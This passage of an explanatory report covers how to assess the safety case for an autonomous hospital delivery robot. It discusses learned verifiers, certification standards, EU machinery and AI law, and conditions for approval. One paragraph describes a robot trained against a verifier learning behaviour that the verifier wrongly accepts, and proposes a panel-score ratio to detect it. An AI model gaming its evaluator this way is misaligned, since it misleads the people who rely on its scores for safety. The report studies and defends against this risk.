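| A trained neural network | A vision-language model scores the video | May fail on scenes unlike its training data |
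| The robot's own model | The policy reports how uncertain it was about its action | Describes the model's state and only indirectly the task |

Wan and colleagues found that more available verifiers were less credible, a pattern they summed up as "no free checker". This is a judgement about a varied literature, since the verifiers share no common scale. Formal methods fit the pattern least well, because they take little effort to repeat and gave the strongest guarantees in the survey, provided they had accurate positions to work from.

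The survey's most useful finding for a safety officer may be that, across the benchmarks that check safety separately from task success, robots that complete more tasks are not safer. A manufacturer's figure for completed deliveries is therefore not evidence that its robot will be safe at the corner.

A verifier also makes mistakes, and Wan and colleagues set out how to measure them. The usual method is to compare its scores with human judgements of the same recordings. They want researchers to report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, along with the number of independent runs, how often two human judges agree, and what kind of recordings the verifier saw. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between real video and video generated by another AI model.

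A verifier's agreement with people is not enough if engineers also used it to train the robot, because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the robot before and after training with both that verifier and a panel of others, then dividing the gain in the panel's score by the gain in the training verifier's score. If the training verifier's score rises from 60 to 90 but the panel's rises only from 60 to 66, the ratio is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the improvement appears in the panel's score.

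Retraining also changes the situations the robot gets into, so an error margin calculated for the old version may no longer hold. Engineers can search for bad behaviour that a verifier accepts, but Wan and colleagues found that nobody in robotics had done this for a learned verifier. In the hospital's safety case, a good score from the verifier used to train the robot should count as very weak evidence.

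### What standards and law require

Researchers have proposed ways of certifying autonomous systems, but their proposals are not binding. Luckcuck recommended using explicit rules and logic for a robot's high-level decisions, so that engineers can prove things about those decisions and explain them, and keeping neural networks for tasks such as recognising images. Lyons and colleagues relied more on transparency and training. According to *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, some standards already recommend formal methods and can require them, but formal results may not provide what regulators expect.

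UL 4600, the American standard for self-driving products, requires a safety case. The American National Standards Institute's catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), lists the third edition, from March 2023, as the most recent. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL 4600 concerns the quality of the argument, so it is not a test.

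UL Standards & Engagement gives an example from a talk by Phil Koopman, an engineer who worked on UL 4600. A manufacturer could argue that its vehicle avoids pedestrians because it steers round those it detects and stops if it cannot. An assessor at the blind corner would object that this covers only detected pedestrians, so the argument needs another subclaim about those the sensor misses. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. It is written for vehicles, but ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) notes that many of the first edition's prompts also apply to other autonomous systems, so a hospital could borrow them.

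The standard closest to requiring explanations is IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It was still in development when Luckcuck wrote in 2021, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published it in 2022. It is voluntary and defines levels of transparency for users, certifiers, accident investigators and other groups.

The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, sets requirements for design and testing. According to ANSI, its changes include a test for the maximum force that one class of robot can exert. ANSI also says that the American version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of the international standard and replaces the 2012 version. It no longer treats "collaborative robot" as a type of machine and focuses on the application instead, according to ANSI. For example, an arm that hands a worker a cardboard box may need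 different safeguards when it hands over a knife. A hospital porter robot is not an industrial robot, but the same principle applies, because it may be safe in a basement corridor and unsafe outside a children's ward.

The law is stricter for self-driving cars. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, already in force, require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to report data from vehicles in use. Authorities also assess the manufacturer's safety concept and test results, including simulation results.

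The law most relevant to a delivery robot in a European hospital is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in effect. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must assess the risks, remove hazards where possible, and keep a technical file that includes the results of calculations, tests and inspections. The list of required documents does not include formal proof, though a manufacturer could submit it. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or both. A robot in a public corridor has no enclosed zone, so it would have to detect people and obstacles to comply.

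Where relevant, the regulation requires a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This may not help much at the corner, because a planner with a fixed model might not count as self-evolving, and the definition of an operator covers people who install, run, clean or move the machine, but not a patient walking towards it.

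The regulation also requires such machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance if a national authority asks. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a case in which a workplace would want more than this. A forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A hospital should therefore require access to the robot's logs in its purchase contract.

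According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The delivery robot's person detector could fall into this category if it keeps learning.

The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational-safety body KAN, reports that the EU published an amending law in July 2026, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which only the Machinery Regulation will set such requirements. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* adds that the European Commission must now transfer the relevant parts of the AI Act in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid a second conformity assessment. Ståhl and Romani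 object that for two years no law will guarantee workers the protections, although manufacturers can follow technical standards.

| Rule or proposal | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research proposals for certification | Varies: proof, transparency or training | Not binding |
| UL 4600 | Argument, with evidence | Published, voluntary |
| IEEE 7001 | Explanation and other transparency | Published, voluntary |
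| ISO 10218:2025 and R15.06-2025 | Design measures and tests | Published, for industrial robots |
| EU type approval for automated vehicles | Tests and an assessed safety concept | In force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and tests, with explanation for some machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for machinery | Moving into machinery law | Due to apply from 2 August 2028 |

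### Making the decision

The assessor can approve the robot, approve it with limits on where it operates or how fast it moves, require a person to approve its plans, or refuse it. The decision should depend on the weakest subclaim that the top claim needs, however strong the others are.

The weakest subclaim about the corner is that the sensor's errors are independent. Until the engineers have run the 2,240 trials with the dummy, the assessor should approve the robot only on condition that it always creeps there. This takes at most about 13 minutes of robot time a day, and safety at the corner then depends on creeping being safe, not on the sensor's miss rate. In an earlier test, somebody who kept walking hit a slow robot in a narrow corridor, so the engineers should test creeping with people who do not look up.

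If the trials succeed, the assessor can allow full speed, but only outside visiting hours, because the engineers collected their evidence in quieter hours, with fewer wheelchairs and visitors to confuse the sensor. Nothing in the model requires this restriction. Even if somebody were behind the corner 5% of the time, four clear readings would keep the robot within its limit for miss rates up to 15.1%.

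Human approval suits decisions that are rare and can wait, such as a new route through a ward. At the corner, somebody would have to approve 200 crossings a day, and a person who saw only the robot's display would see the same misleading "clear". The Machinery Regulation also allows a remote supervisor only to start or stop an autonomous mobile machine or send it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or by camera.

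The assessor should refuse approval if the robot can seriously hurt people even when it moves very slowly, or if no acceptable limit removes the danger. The assessor should also refuse if the case depends on explanations that the manufacturer will not let anyone test by rerunning the planner.

The written decision should state the claim, the limits, the software version, the remaining doubts and who accepted them. It should also name the events that reopen the case:

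| Event | Why it reopens the case | What to do meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot meets somebody after four clear readings | With independent errors, this should happen about once in seven years | Creep at every blind corner |
| A collision | The claim allowed at most a 1% chance of one in a month | Stop the robot and preserve its logs |
| An update to the person detector or the planner | The trials and crossings describe the old version | Creep until the engineers repeat the affected tests |
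| A new ward layout, route or timetable | People may be behind the corner more often than 2% of the time | Creep and count the people met |
| Reviewers miss most of the planted faults | Their approval no longer supports the claim | Disregard the reviews and reassess the case without them |

The third edition of UL 4600 added requirements for the safety case after an incident. Under the Machinery Regulation, national authorities can order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a machine that presents a risk, even if it meets every requirement.

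Software updates will probably reopen the case most often. If the manufacturer changed the person detector every month, the hospital would have to spend 37 hours a month on the dummy trials alone. The hospital could ask for fewer updates, or skip the trials and let the robot creep, which takes only about seven hours of robot time a month.
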